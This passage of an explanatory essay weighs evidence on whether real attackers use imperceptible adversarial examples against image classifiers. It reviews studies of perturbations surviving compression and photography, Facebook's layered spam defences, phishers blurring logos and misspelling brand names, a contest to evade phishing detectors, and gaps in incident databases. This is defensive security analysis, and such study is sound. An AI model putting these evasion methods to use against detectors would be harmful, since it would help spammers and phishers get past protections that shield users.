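The starting rate is higher than the 75.0% average for these six models in the full test, probably because this sample was easier. Two older attacks also did about 10 points better on it. None of the operations brings the attack close to failure, although it was designed to withstand only changes in brightness and colour. Smaller perturbations may survive less well. In segmentation, Arnab and colleagues largely overcame JPEG compression by adapting their attack, but a perturbation computed at half size did no harm at full size.

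A camera is a greater obstacle because lighting, angle, blur and sensor noise change between shots. In slides for a talk, Hammel shows an altered stop sign that a network classifies as a speed limit of 50 with 99.9% confidence when given the raw file. Given a smartphone photo of the same altered image, the network classifies it as a stop sign with 97.6% confidence. However, Kurakin and colleagues found that many printed perturbations survived being photographed, so this one example is weak evidence that cameras defeat such attacks. Hammel suggests that an attacker could use a larger sticker, but the change would then be perceptible. Imperceptible perturbations are therefore a more plausible threat to services that accept uploaded files than to a car that films the road.

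### Do real attackers compute gradients?

An attack can work on a commercial system without anyone outside a laboratory using it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals rarely have a reason to use such attacks, because they pick the cheapest method that works, and cheap methods still work. The paper quotes the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than the optimisation.

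Their first case study describes how Facebook fights spam. A post has to pass four layers of checks, which look in turn for automation, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. The image classifiers that researchers often attack are mostly in the last layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped the post, and the first layer is designed to stop the rapid, repeated queries that a black-box attack needs.

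For the second, they searched the logs of a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were altered company names (25 pages), blurred logos (23) and cropping (20). None of these requires a gradient, and phishers have used such tricks against text recognition for decades.

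The third is a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams evaded every detector, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The winners used the fewest queries but took all 42 days, while a single contestant finished on day 12 with 608 queries. Researchers usually count only queries, which leaves out the human time and expertise an attack requires.

The log study is weaker evidence than it looks. It covered only pages on which the detector was uncertain, but a strong gradient attack makes a network confidently wrong, so pages altered that way would never be among them. The researchers also picked out candidates by eye, which is a poor way to find changes that people can't see. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to prove whether an evasive sample came from a gradient or a good guess. In their conference poster, they concede that real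 attackers may compute gradients even though no one can prove it yet.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a different reply, arguing that the detector's weakness would matter even if an attacker never computed a gradient. The attacker could still make random changes and keep the best ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues about systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't query those systems and the features of network traffic constrain one another in ways that pixels don't.

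The argument that these attacks take too much effort may also have weakened for images since 2022. Jia et al. and Liu et al. have both published their code, which saves an attacker some of the engineering. But the code doesn't get a spammer past Facebook's other layers of defense, and blurring a logo is still easier.

### What incident records can show

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures as of August 2022. The word "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In their 2023 talk, they said they found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. The search covered only those two terms and predates all the commercial models in the table above. They don't describe searching reports of official investigations, so their result can't rule out a confirmed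 case there or in the four years since.

Other collections don't fill the gap. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* assembles 32 AI security incidents and notes that published accounts often omit crucial facts about the company and the application. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* lists adversarial examples in a phishing detector's logs as an incident, but this is not a confirmed case of harm from an imperceptible perturbation. The entry closely resembles the case study by Apruzzese and colleagues, in which the "adversarial examples" were mostly blurred, cropped or misspelt logos.

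A lack of reported attacks would be good evidence of safety only if victims usually noticed attacks, identified the cause and published it. Victims are unlikely to notice or identify an imperceptible perturbation, because the picture looks normal and the failure looks like an ordinary mistake by the network. If investigators recognised one attack in ten and published one in ten of those, there would be about a 60% chance that none of fifty successful attacks became public.
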